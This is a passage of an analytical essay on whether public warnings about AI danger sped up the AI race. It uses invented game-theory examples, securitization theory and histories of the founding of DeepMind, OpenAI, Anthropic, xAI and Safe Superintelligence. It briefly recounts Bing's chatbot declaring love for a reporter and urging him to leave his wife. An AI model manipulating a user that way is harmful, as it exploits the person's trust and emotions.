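Engineers who approve a reactor or an aircraft work to a risk threshold, a level of danger above which someone must act. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, argue that talk of an AI arms race is helping companies avoid such limits. They call this safety co-option because companies keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning.

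Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard of comparison from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 per million people each year, roughly the level of danger people accept in everyday life. He also thought engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide whether to accept it. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West say companies have set their own.

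One of their examples is the safety case, which traditionally sets out evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have used the term for claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or saying what level of risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West find similarly loose standards in the military. Tests of a model's general abilities can't establish whether it is fit to help choose targets. Yet a US Defense Department task force on such models tested general abilities and was then replaced by a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The argument that China will develop the technology first makes this shift seem reasonable, because careful testing takes time.

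The history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount shows that rivalry need not have this effect. American engineers and officials set strict limits for nuclear plants during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Race talk probably does more damage when a technology has no agreed limits to defend, as is true of AI. Khlaaf and Myers West also doubted that the models were as capable as their makers said. Later progress has weakened that doubt, but not their complaint about who decides how much danger is acceptable.

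They object to talk of China and also to warnings about human extinction, which they consider speculative. But the warnings show how much danger some developers seem ready to accept. Tan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have each put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 20 percent, or roughly 1 percent a year over 20 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be about 100 times Starr's limit. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might likewise tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

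### Two states deciding whether to build

An invented example shows how fear of AI and fear of a rival push in different directions. Its numbers are also invented and do not estimate real risks. Each of two states either builds superintelligence or holds back. Each state loses *L* in a catastrophe. If only one state builds and no catastrophe happens, the builder gains *B* from its lead and the other state loses *D*. If both build, neither leads. The chance of catastrophe is *p* if one state builds and *q* if both do.

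If a state expects its rival to build, building as well raises the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, which adds an expected loss of (*q* − *p*)*L*. Holding back leaves the rival with a lead, which brings an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*D*. The state therefore builds if (*q* − *p*)*L* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*. If it expects its rival to hold back, it builds if the expected gain from a lead, (1 − *p*)*B*, is greater than the expected loss from a catastrophe, *pL*.

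Let *p* be 0.1, *q* be 0.2 and *B* be 20. The table shows what happens as *L* and *D* change.

| Cost of catastrophe (*L*) | Cost of a rival's lead (*D*) | If the rival builds | If the rival holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | Build | Build | Both build |
| 300 | 20 | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |
| 100 | 300 | Build | Build | Both build |
| 300 | 300 | Build | Hold back | Depends on trust |

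In the first row, a state that builds adds 10 to its own average losses. It builds anyway, because building avoids a loss of 18 if the other state builds and brings a gain of 18 if the other holds back. Both states therefore build, and each loses 20 on average, although neither would lose anything if both held back. If a warning convinces them that AI is three times as dangerous, the added loss rises to 30, which is more than 18, so each state holds back whatever the other does.

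A warning about the rival raises *D* and leaves both states building. It also makes them much harder to persuade to hold back later. With these probabilities, a state will hold back while its rival builds only if *L* is more than nine times *D*, so *L* must exceed 180 when *D* is 20 and 2,700 when *D* is 300.

If people fear both AI and the rival, each state wants to do whatever the other does. With both costs at 300, a state does better to hold back only if it is at least 95 percent sure that its rival will too. If *L* rises to 1,000, a state needs to be only about 67 percent sure. A louder warning about AI therefore helps, but an equally loud warning about the rival can undo most of its effect. In this example, which threat the speaker names matters more than how loudly they warn.

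Real warnings seldom change just one number. Describing superintelligence as enormously powerful can raise at once the fear of AI, the fear of a rival and the hope of gain. Suppose *L* and *D* are both 300 and states also come to think that a lead is worth 100 instead of 20. Although its fear of AI has tripled, each state will now build even if it is certain that the other will hold back, because the expected gain of 90 is more than the expected loss of 30.

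The example also assumes that a second project adds to the danger. If one superintelligence is as dangerous as two, *q* equals *p*, and a state that expects its rival to build has nothing to lose by building too, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model, where two states choose when to deploy AGI and the first to do so takes all the gains. Suppose deployment costs 10, success is worth 100, the chance of success is one half, and every country loses 300 if it fails. The state that deploys first can expect to lose 110, while the one that waits can expect to lose 150. If every country instead loses 3,000 from failure, the expected losses become 1,460 and 1,500. The gap is still 40 because the loss from failure falls equally on both states and cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the conditions under which states rush to deploy despite expecting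 a loss the suicide region.

This result depends on the rival deploying if the first state waits. In the two-state example, raising *L* can still persuade a state to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, even when *q* equals *p*. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could give states time to wait, at least until one of them is close to success. Warnings about AI are therefore much less likely to slow a race once each government is convinced the other won't stop.

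Tan's model also shows how a warning about AI can speed up a race even if it mentions no enemy. Suppose a state thinks its own project has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. If failure costs 300, the advantage of deploying first over waiting is 70 instead of 40, because the state also believes it is sparing the world a more reckless attempt. If failure costs 3,000, the advantage is 340. The more such a state fears AI, the more it wants to be first. Tan therefore expects that even a limited AI disaster, which many people hope would frighten governments into cooperating, would speed up a race between states that each trust their own engineers more than the other's.

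## The case that warnings change little, or slow AI down

Many people who follow AI closely doubt that warnings speed it up. Some think companies would be building AI just as quickly if nobody had called it dangerous, because they expect to make money from it. Others think the warnings have frightened politicians into making rules that hold back useful technology. These two groups also disagree with each other about whether warnings have much effect.

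### Money before words

The AI boom began before the best-known public warnings, so those warnings can't have started it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems followed in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction in May. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, dates the commercial "arms race" from ChatGPT's release and the flood of doom predictions from shortly afterwards. But researchers had been warning about AI for many years before 2022, and some founders of the leading companies had listened to them, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect from earlier warnings.

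Leicht set out the commercial explanation in March 2025, as a reason to doubt that the state would soon take charge of AI. Leicht argued that the most promising route to advanced AI was to build products people would pay for, so companies had a reason to improve them whether or not officials were afraid. Venture capital funded the work, and competition between American laboratories kept them from growing complacent. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, might never have progressed without the state's money and direction.

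Leicht also thought the AI systems of the time were worth far more to the economy than to the armed forces. An office assistant that makes occasional mistakes can still earn money, but a military system has to be much more reliable. AI contracts were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and Leicht saw no sign that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a large scale. China's Communist Party seemed to treat AI laboratories more like carmakers than weapons manufacturers.

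A takeover also faced political obstacles. It would have been expensive, and the technology investors and executives in President Trump's coalition wanted the government to spend less and leave their industry alone. Even a planned cryptocurrency reserve, which would have benefited some of them directly, met opposition inside the coalition. Officials who worried most about China could see that American companies were ahead, so they had little reason to disrupt them. Leicht points out that phones, computers and the internet became vital to national power while private companies mostly provided them.

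Commercial ties can also make a threat harder to believe. *High vs. Low AGI* gives the example of the European Union and Russia, which kept trading gas through a deep political crisis. A European company that uses Chinese AI hardware without trouble may likewise ignore American officials who call it a danger. But European governments gave up much of that gas after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which suggests that commercial ties are more likely to survive warnings of a threat than a war.

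The sums involved favor the commercial explanation. Techdirt estimates that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had put $1.6 billion into organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. The private investment that Trump announced for Stargate was about 300 times as large. The comparison is rough, because it sets estimated grants against planned investment. It also can't measure influence, since an open letter costs almost nothing to write.

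Even a warning that attracts a lot of money may not bring AI much closer. Suppose spending on AI doubles every *d* years, and a warning permanently raises it by a fraction *s*. Spending then reaches each level *d* × log₂(1 + *s*) years earlier. If spending doubles every year, an extra 5 percent brings the date forward by about 26 days, and an extra 50 percent by about seven months. A warning does more if it makes spending grow faster. If each doubling takes 11 months instead of 12, ten doublings take ten months less, and the gain grows with each further doubling. These numbers are invented, but by this reasoning a warning seems to matter most when it creates a new competitor that makes every company hurry, and much less when it persuades a few more people to invest.

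The commercial explanation is weaker where investors fund AI long before it makes a profit, because their investment then depends on what they believe AI will become. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies constantly say that AGI is months or weeks away, and this claim is central to their pitch to investors. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly research group, describes AI investment as a historically large speculative bubble. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he observes that even politicians who criticize AI rarely doubt that it will transform the economy.

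If so, talk helps drive investment, but it need not be about danger. A promise of enormous profits would work as well, and probably better. Anyone who claims that the warnings increased investment has to show that fear of AI persuaded investors whom ordinary optimism would not have.

### What the speech-act model leaves out

Wæver's original theory gives the speaker a great deal of power. Other security scholars have argued for two decades that this is too simple, and most of their criticisms make it harder to attribute later events to a warning.

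Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitization theory neglects the audience because it borrows too much from Austin. Unlike a bride who says "I do", a politician who announces a threat has to win people over, and they may bargain or refuse. An investor, a senator and an engineer may hear the same sentence about AI and weigh it against different interests, so nobody can infer its effect from its wording. Balzacq also stressed that events outside the speech help persuade people. A senator who becomes alarmed about AI after reading an open letter has probably also tried a chatbot, which may have contributed to the alarm. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* still lists the audience as the part of the theory that most needs work.

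*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) argues that securitization theory contains two incompatible ideas. One is that a speech act has force of its own and can even create the speaker's authority. The other is that speakers and their words draw their power from the setting, including who the speaker is and what people already believe. Stritzel prefers the second idea. Applied to AI, it implies that people listen to the heads of AI companies because the companies' products work, and that their warnings add little to the effect the products have already had.

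In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety and held no public office, called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large AI training. He later said he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but people listened. He had been giving similar warnings for years to a much smaller audience, and the main thing that had changed was that millions of people had now used ChatGPT. That probably explains the attention better than the idea that the warning itself gave him authority.

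Stritzel also asks which audience matters when there are several, and whether the idea of an audience makes sense under a dictator. The second question matters for AI because China is one of the two countries in the supposed race. If its leaders decide that AI is a matter of survival, they may not need to persuade anyone outside a small circle, and foreigners may never hear the speech that persuaded it.

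A third critic, McDonald (2008), argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the theory is too narrow in three ways. It focuses on what powerful people say and neglects images, such as the television pictures of September 11. It looks for a single moment when an issue becomes a security matter, and it assumes that people define security only by naming threats.

McDonald's example of the second problem is the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that rescued more than 400 asylum seekers bound for Australia in August 2001. The Australian government sent the military to stop the ship and described the passengers as a threat. Australia had already been locking up asylum seekers in detention centers for years, and nationalist politicians had been campaigning against immigration since the mid-1990s, so the case fits the theory less well than it first seems to. The open letters of 2023 may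 have been a similar moment, when years of research, fiction and investment became visible.

AI's equivalent of the September 11 pictures came in February 2023, when the *New York Times* put on its front page a reporter's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) calls the conversation the turning point in how the press covered AI, even though it included no formal warning or request for emergency powers.

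Lene Hansen, a Danish scholar, asked in 2000 about people who can't speak. A woman who would be in more danger if she reported a threat cannot securitize it, so a theory based on speech leaves her out. Bertrand's *Can the subaltern securitize?* (2018) describes three ways this happens. People may have no chance to speak, listeners may not recognize what they say as a claim about security, or listeners may understand the claim and reject it. Bertrand adds that well-meaning people who speak for the silenced can silence them again.

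Researchers who interviewed early signatories of the pause letter found that most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it described and were more worried about present-day problems. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". But the public heard a warning about the end of humanity. Hansen's criticism also suggests that the best-known warnings are a biased sample. Company heads get more attention, and they are the people most likely to go on building AI after they warn about it. A study of famous warnings may therefore find that warning and building go together even if most people who warn about AI never build any.

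Leicht found it telling that Trump hardly mentioned national security when he presented Stargate, although it would have been an easy boast. *How to do things with silence* objects to this kind of reasoning, arguing that an analyst who interprets a silence mostly reveals what they expected to hear.

Didier Bigo and others in the Paris School go further and argue that an issue often becomes a security matter without any dramatic speech, because police officers, border guards and surveillance agencies, whom Bigo calls "managers of unease", handle it every day. Immigration became one in Europe largely because governments gave the work to the police. By analogy, AI could become one through officials deciding on export licenses or procurement offices renewing contracts. Bigo would expect the process to begin with small defense contracts like those that reassured Leicht in 2025. If Bigo is right,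 warnings matter less at first than people think, but a warning that leads a government to create an office may have effects long after people have forgotten the speech.

### Fear as a brake

The opposite complaint is that warnings work too well. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. He, Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley accept that AI can do real harm but object to threat inflation, which they think news organizations reward. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that its article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as its article on the best. Voters then become frightened, and politicians, feeling they have to act, regulate whichever danger is most prominent. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues compare this with the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and domestic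 spying after September 11.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute in Washington, believes that fears about new technologies rise and fall in a predictable cycle. Its 2023 paper *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* advised governments to put off any new law aimed at generative AI until the cycle reached its final stage. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, another Washington institute, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the 1960s predictions of famine.

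This history is less reassuring than it sounds, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. Farmers avoided many of the predicted famines by growing higher-yielding crops, and fear of hunger was one reason governments and foundations paid to develop those crops. The famine warnings sped up a technology that would help prevent famine, not one they had warned about.

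The evidence that fear of AI has produced strict rules is mixed. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that American lawmakers had introduced more than 90 bills about AI by the middle of 2023, and nearly 600 in the states and 100 in Congress by April 2024. The two counts come from different trackers, and most bills never become law. The State Department paid $250,000 for a report that recommended outlawing AI models above a certain level of computing power, but it commissioned the report in November 2022, months before the open letters. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that most governments had not acted on the most extreme proposals. They cite Italy as a government that did stop an AI product, but it banned ChatGPT for only about a month in 2023, over privacy concerns.

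California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. Groups worried about existential risk supported it, start-ups and university researchers campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The European Union's AI Act is better evidence for the technopanic argument because it became law. Techdirt credits the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, with persuading the EU to include general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, later said that the EU might have set the bar too high. But the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When OpenAI held back its video generator Sora from Europe in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the need to comply with regulation, which probably included older laws on privacy and competition. OpenAI had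 already built Sora by then, so the rules delayed its use by Europeans but not the technology itself, and only a delay to the technology would count against acceleration.

More recent complaints about fear concern dangers other than an existential threat. The Fulcrum objects to state laws that ban AI therapy tools or limit AI companions, and attributes them to parents' anger about social media. City Journal's *The Techlash Is Silly* (2026) criticizes Governor Kathy Hochul of New York for reversing course on driverless cars, although research has found that Waymo's cars are up to 96 percent less likely than human drivers to have crashes that cause injuries. A drivers' group supported by Uber welcomed the reversal. Local opposition to data centers might slow AI development itself, because laboratories need computing power, but residents worry mostly about land, water and electricity bills.

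The technopanic critics are right that fear can stop a technology, but it is usually fear of something that touches people's own lives. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* unintentionally supports this when it accuses campaigners of surveying people to find whichever message will turn them against AI. Campaigners would have little need to search for a message if talk of extinction were already slowing AI down.

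Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 also describes a backlash. Fear of AI peaked that year and then fell, and the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen to warnings of doom. If frightening proposals united start-ups, investors and politicians against all regulation, the warnings may have made even modest rules harder to pass, and so sped up AI development. But opponents of regulation had strong commercial reasons to organize anyway, so this effect is as hard to prove as the others.

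### Where the positions part

People who stress profit think the same companies would have built the same systems without the warnings, while the technopanic critics and those who fear a self-fulfilling race both think that warnings change what governments do. General trends can't settle this disagreement, because commercial growth, rivalry and alarm all increased together after 2022. Individual decisions are more informative. If someone gave up another career to start a laboratory because of a warning, or a government paid for a weapon before any company or general wanted it, money and rivalry don't explain the decision well.

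**Does a threat to humanity come to be seen as a threat to the nation?** *The art of constructing (in)security* studies two American documentaries, *Countdown to Zero* and *Nuclear Tipping Point*, that present nuclear weapons as an existential threat to win support for disarmament. But *Countdown to Zero* also shows crowds cheering after Chinese and Indian nuclear tests, and a North Korean rally with pictures of a missile. An American viewer could easily conclude that the danger lies in foreigners having the bomb.

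Something similar can happen within a single policy. In June 2023, US Senator Josh Hawley published principles for AI legislation that covered privacy, children, the harms of unchecked development, and keeping AI from the country's adversaries. Dan Hendrycks, who organized the extinction statement, spoke that year of a multinational laboratory and a joint agreement to slow down. Two years later he co-wrote the plan for deterrence by sabotage, which depends on each government treating its rival's laboratories as a threat.

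Writers disagree about whether anyone can convey the danger of AI without emergency language. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that "panic is necessary" because people can't otherwise deal with a threat to the whole species. The technopanic critics think that calm argument is possible and that panic drowns it out. McDonald gives them some theoretical support by showing that people can talk about security as something to build. When Turkey claimed in the 1990s that it was violating Kurds' rights for the sake of security, Amnesty International responded with a report called *No Security Without Human Rights*. McDonald also cites Rita Abrahamsen, who places risks on a continuous scale between ordinary politics and emergency.

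The pause letter gives some support to each side. Its warning about losing control of civilization drew an enormous audience, which a letter about copyright or biased software probably would not have reached. But many of its signatories wanted to talk about ordinary problems like these, and few people who heard about the letter learned that.

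## How fear of AI shaped the founding of the leading AI companies

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, argues that the people who most feared AI did more than anyone else to start the race to build it. In *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (Salon, 2024), Torres lists companies they founded or funded, and the conferences and websites where they brought early researchers together. Torres finds it plausible that without these people, nobody would be racing to build AGI.

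Similarly, Altman wrote on Twitter on February 3, 2023, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. In the message, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get money when few respectable people took AGI seriously, and with being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing a critic, and joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. But Altman had helped make the decision to start OpenAI, so he was in a position to know what influenced it.

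Most of Torres's evidence concerns personal and financial ties. It shows that people who feared AI were present when the companies were founded. But their warnings accelerated AI only if the money, the researchers or the ambition to build AGI would otherwise have come later, and whether that is true differs by company.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, which Legg already thought was dangerous. In a 2009 talk quoted in Torres's Truthdig article *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Legg said that a machine well above human level could design even more powerful machines, and that "we have almost no idea how to deal with this". Nobody he had asked expected a practical theory of safe AI within about ten years. In 2011 he wrote on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had created, that AGI was his "number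 1 risk for this century".

DeepMind's founders found their first investor through Yudkowsky's circle. In 2006 Yudkowsky had started the annual Singularity Summit with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. A newsletter's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. According to Torres, Hassabis then followed Thiel to his mansion and asked for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the next year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had persuaded him that AGI might be an existential threat.

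Fear seems to explain Tallinn's investment better than Thiel's. Thiel had heard the warnings, since *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* notes that he was an early funder of Yudkowsky's research institute. But LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that he backed DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Someone who had invested out of fear would be unlikely to lose interest because the idea had become popular.

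Hassabis had other motives. Mallaby describes him as a scientist who wanted to understand reality better than Newton and Einstein had. His interviewer at Stanford's business school recalled DeepMind's original plan as solving intelligence and then everything else (Stanford GSB, 2026). Hassabis worried about safety and hoped to bring the best researchers together in one secluded project, but he would probably have wanted to build AGI even if nobody had called it dangerous.

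Yudkowsky promoted AGI as well as warning about it. In 2001 he created an email list, to which Legg contributed, whose stated subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", meaning the moment when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. The Summit covered both the promise and the dangers of AGI. In his message, Altman credits Yudkowsky with making people interested in AGI, and some of that interest came from Yudkowsky's enthusiasm.

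DeepMind might have started later without the Summit, as Torres says, but it probably would have found funding quickly. Google bought the company in 2014, and Facebook had offered more. The more lasting effect may have been that Google's purchase frightened two men with enough money or connections to start a competitor.

### OpenAI

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind, and his boasting about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may have encouraged Google to buy the company. Musk made his own offer in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard DeepMind for humanity. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose Google, mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, and Musk came to see Hassabis as a danger.

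In 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. On May 25 he sent Musk an email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought many of the 50 or so best researchers might join, and proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

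Altman promised in the same email to support all regulation. But a month later, he advised Musk to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter about regulating AI. They announced OpenAI that December.

Elon Musk testified on April 28, 2026, that Google co-founder Larry Page had dismissed his worries about AI and called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. He said this insult was the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

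Musk was testifying in his own lawsuit, which accused Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own profit. OpenAI's lawyers said he was bitter about losing a power struggle. The trial did not resolve these claims. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

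Emails from OpenAI's early years support Musk's claim that he was afraid, and they are better evidence of motive than testimony from people with billions of dollars at stake. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He wanted OpenAI to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

This fear brought in money. Musk thought announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. In the end he gave about $38 million. He also helped with hiring, and Altman later called him a "talent magnet" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI*).

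OpenAI's mission persuaded some researchers to turn down much higher pay. The company first offered its founding staff $175,000 each, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, he told Musk that the staff were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised their salaries by $100,000. But these people could have worked on AI elsewhere, so hiring them didn't by itself bring AGI closer.

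OpenAI probably made more difference by trying a different approach. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and DeepMind fell behind for a while after underestimating, around 2019, how much AI would improve if researchers made it bigger. OpenAI's leaders had seen the importance of scale earlier. The co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that what mattered was "the size and speed of our experiments", in a document that OpenAI (2024) later published to answer Musk's lawsuit. Without OpenAI, Google might well have taken longer to reach the same conclusion.

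Large experiments cost far more than donors had given OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. That month Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed the same day and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and later, at an unspecified date, a government project. The founders had first feared Google, and fear of China now gave them another reason to raise more money.

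OpenAI's founders soon became afraid of each other. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, but said the company structure Musk wanted would let him do the same. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it over the next four years, about 340 times what Musk had given.

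Fear motivated OpenAI's initial funding, but commercial investment paid for nearly all its growth. It is hard to imagine OpenAI being founded without the fear of Google, although ambition clearly mattered too. Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind, and he later demanded a majority stake in OpenAI. Without that fear, he might still have started an AI laboratory, but perhaps not in 2015 or with Altman and Sutskever.

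### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had said in 2017 that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Anthropic's founders thought that making the most capable AI systems safe required working on them directly. The company has described its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier.

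Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million and put in $25 million himself. Another early investor, according to Torres, was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has given heavily to effective altruism. Tallinn had called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century, so he would probably not have put this money into an ordinary AI company. Of all the foundings, Anthropic's gives the best evidence that fear of AI raised money for building it.

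The people who left OpenAI were already building AI there and would have done much of the same work if they had stayed, so the main effect of the split was to create another competitor.

Anthropic unintentionally sped up its competitor OpenAI. It had built a chatbot by late 2022 but had not released it. According to the LessWrong review, OpenAI heard a false rumor that the release was imminent and hurried out ChatGPT. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Anthropic's caution did little to slow OpenAI, which didn't know how cautious Anthropic was.

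OpenAI would presumably have released a chatbot soon anyway, so the rumor may have brought ChatGPT forward by only weeks or months. This effect came from rivalry between companies rather than from alarm about AI, but the rivalry existed because people worried about safety had left OpenAI and started their own company.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In March 2023, Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. According to OpenAI's timeline, he started his own AI company, xAI, that same month. He was already buying hardware before he announced the company in July. In a May 15 email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, he wrote that purchases of the chips used to train AI were "necessary" and that xAI should pay for them.

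Founding xAI didn't strictly contradict the letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. xAI was new and had no system that powerful. But a pause would have helped it catch up, and it isn't publicly known whether Musk had that in mind.

Musk's fear of AI probably made less difference to xAI than to OpenAI, because he had his own fortune and ChatGPT had just shown that people wanted AI chatbots. By the middle of 2024 xAI had raised $6 billion. Musk has since merged it into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, which the LessWrong review calls strange given how often he warned against letting a big corporation control AI.

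Sutskever reasoned much as Anthropic's founders had. He helped remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, though Altman was back within days. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher, later said he was proud of Sutskever for helping to remove Altman, according to Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*. Hinton had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month. It planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, to keep commercial pressure from interfering, and to improve its systems' abilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead.

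Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within about three months of its founding, eight times as much as Anthropic's first round. By then investors were eager to back well-known AI researchers, so Sutskever could probably have raised a similar sum without mentioning safety. He would also have worked on AI somewhere else if he hadn't started the company. If the company brings superintelligence closer, it will probably do so by finding an approach that the larger laboratories have neglected, as OpenAI once did.

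### "Someone worse will build it"

OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all relied on the argument that careful people should build advanced AI because nobody can stop it and careless people would otherwise build it first. Altman's email of May 2015 contains nearly all of this argument. In it, he gives no reason for thinking that nobody can stop AI, and his claim that many of the 50 or so best researchers would join a single project counts against this. If he was right, the field may have been small enough for those researchers to agree on limits instead. Governments could also have regulated a handful of laboratories more easily than the industry that exists now.

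In 2015 Hassabis tried to bring people together by inviting Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's company SpaceX. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's account, used what they had heard "to double-cross him" by backing OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped for one careful project, but the meeting helped produce a second. Google owned DeepMind, though, so anyone who distrusted Google had good reason not to want DeepMind to be the only project.

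Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because Mallaby's own account suggests that Altman and Musk triggered the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The reviewer adds that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have cooperated on nuclear weapons. These points show only that a race could have been avoided, not that any one of the founders could have prevented it by staying out.

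The claim that someone worse would otherwise build AI is also weaker than it seems, because the founders kept changing their minds about who was worse. Musk invested in DeepMind, then co-founded OpenAI to keep AI out of DeepMind's hands. Sutskever and Brockman came to see Musk as a possible dictator. Amodei and later Sutskever left OpenAI to start new laboratories. If the next group can come to see careful people as careless within a few years, founders should doubt that their own companies will stay careful.

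The argument also leaves out how a new company affects its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing laboratories have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a new company reached superintelligence first, the risk would be only 10 percent, but its arrival makes the others hurry, which raises the risk to 24 percent if one of them wins. If the new company has a one in four chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.25 × 10 percent + 0.75 × 24 percent, or 20.5 percent. The new company has slightly increased the risk despite being far more careful than its rivals, and it would need at least a 29 percent chance of winning to reduce it.

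Founders can hardly know these numbers, and the people most likely to start a company are those most confident that the numbers favor doing so. Suppose ten groups consider founding a laboratory, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it would do more good than harm. There is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will go ahead by mistake, which is enough to create a new competitor even if the others judge correctly and stay out.

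The argument still has some merit. If a reckless laboratory were about to build a superintelligence and a careful one had a good chance of building it first, the careful one should probably try, but no laboratory was close in 2015.

### Whether careful builders make AI safer

Many founders say that careful companies at the frontier also make other companies safer. Their best example is a method that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published in 2017. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of an AI system's behavior, asked which was better, and trained the system to behave in the ways people preferred. Companies later used the method to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

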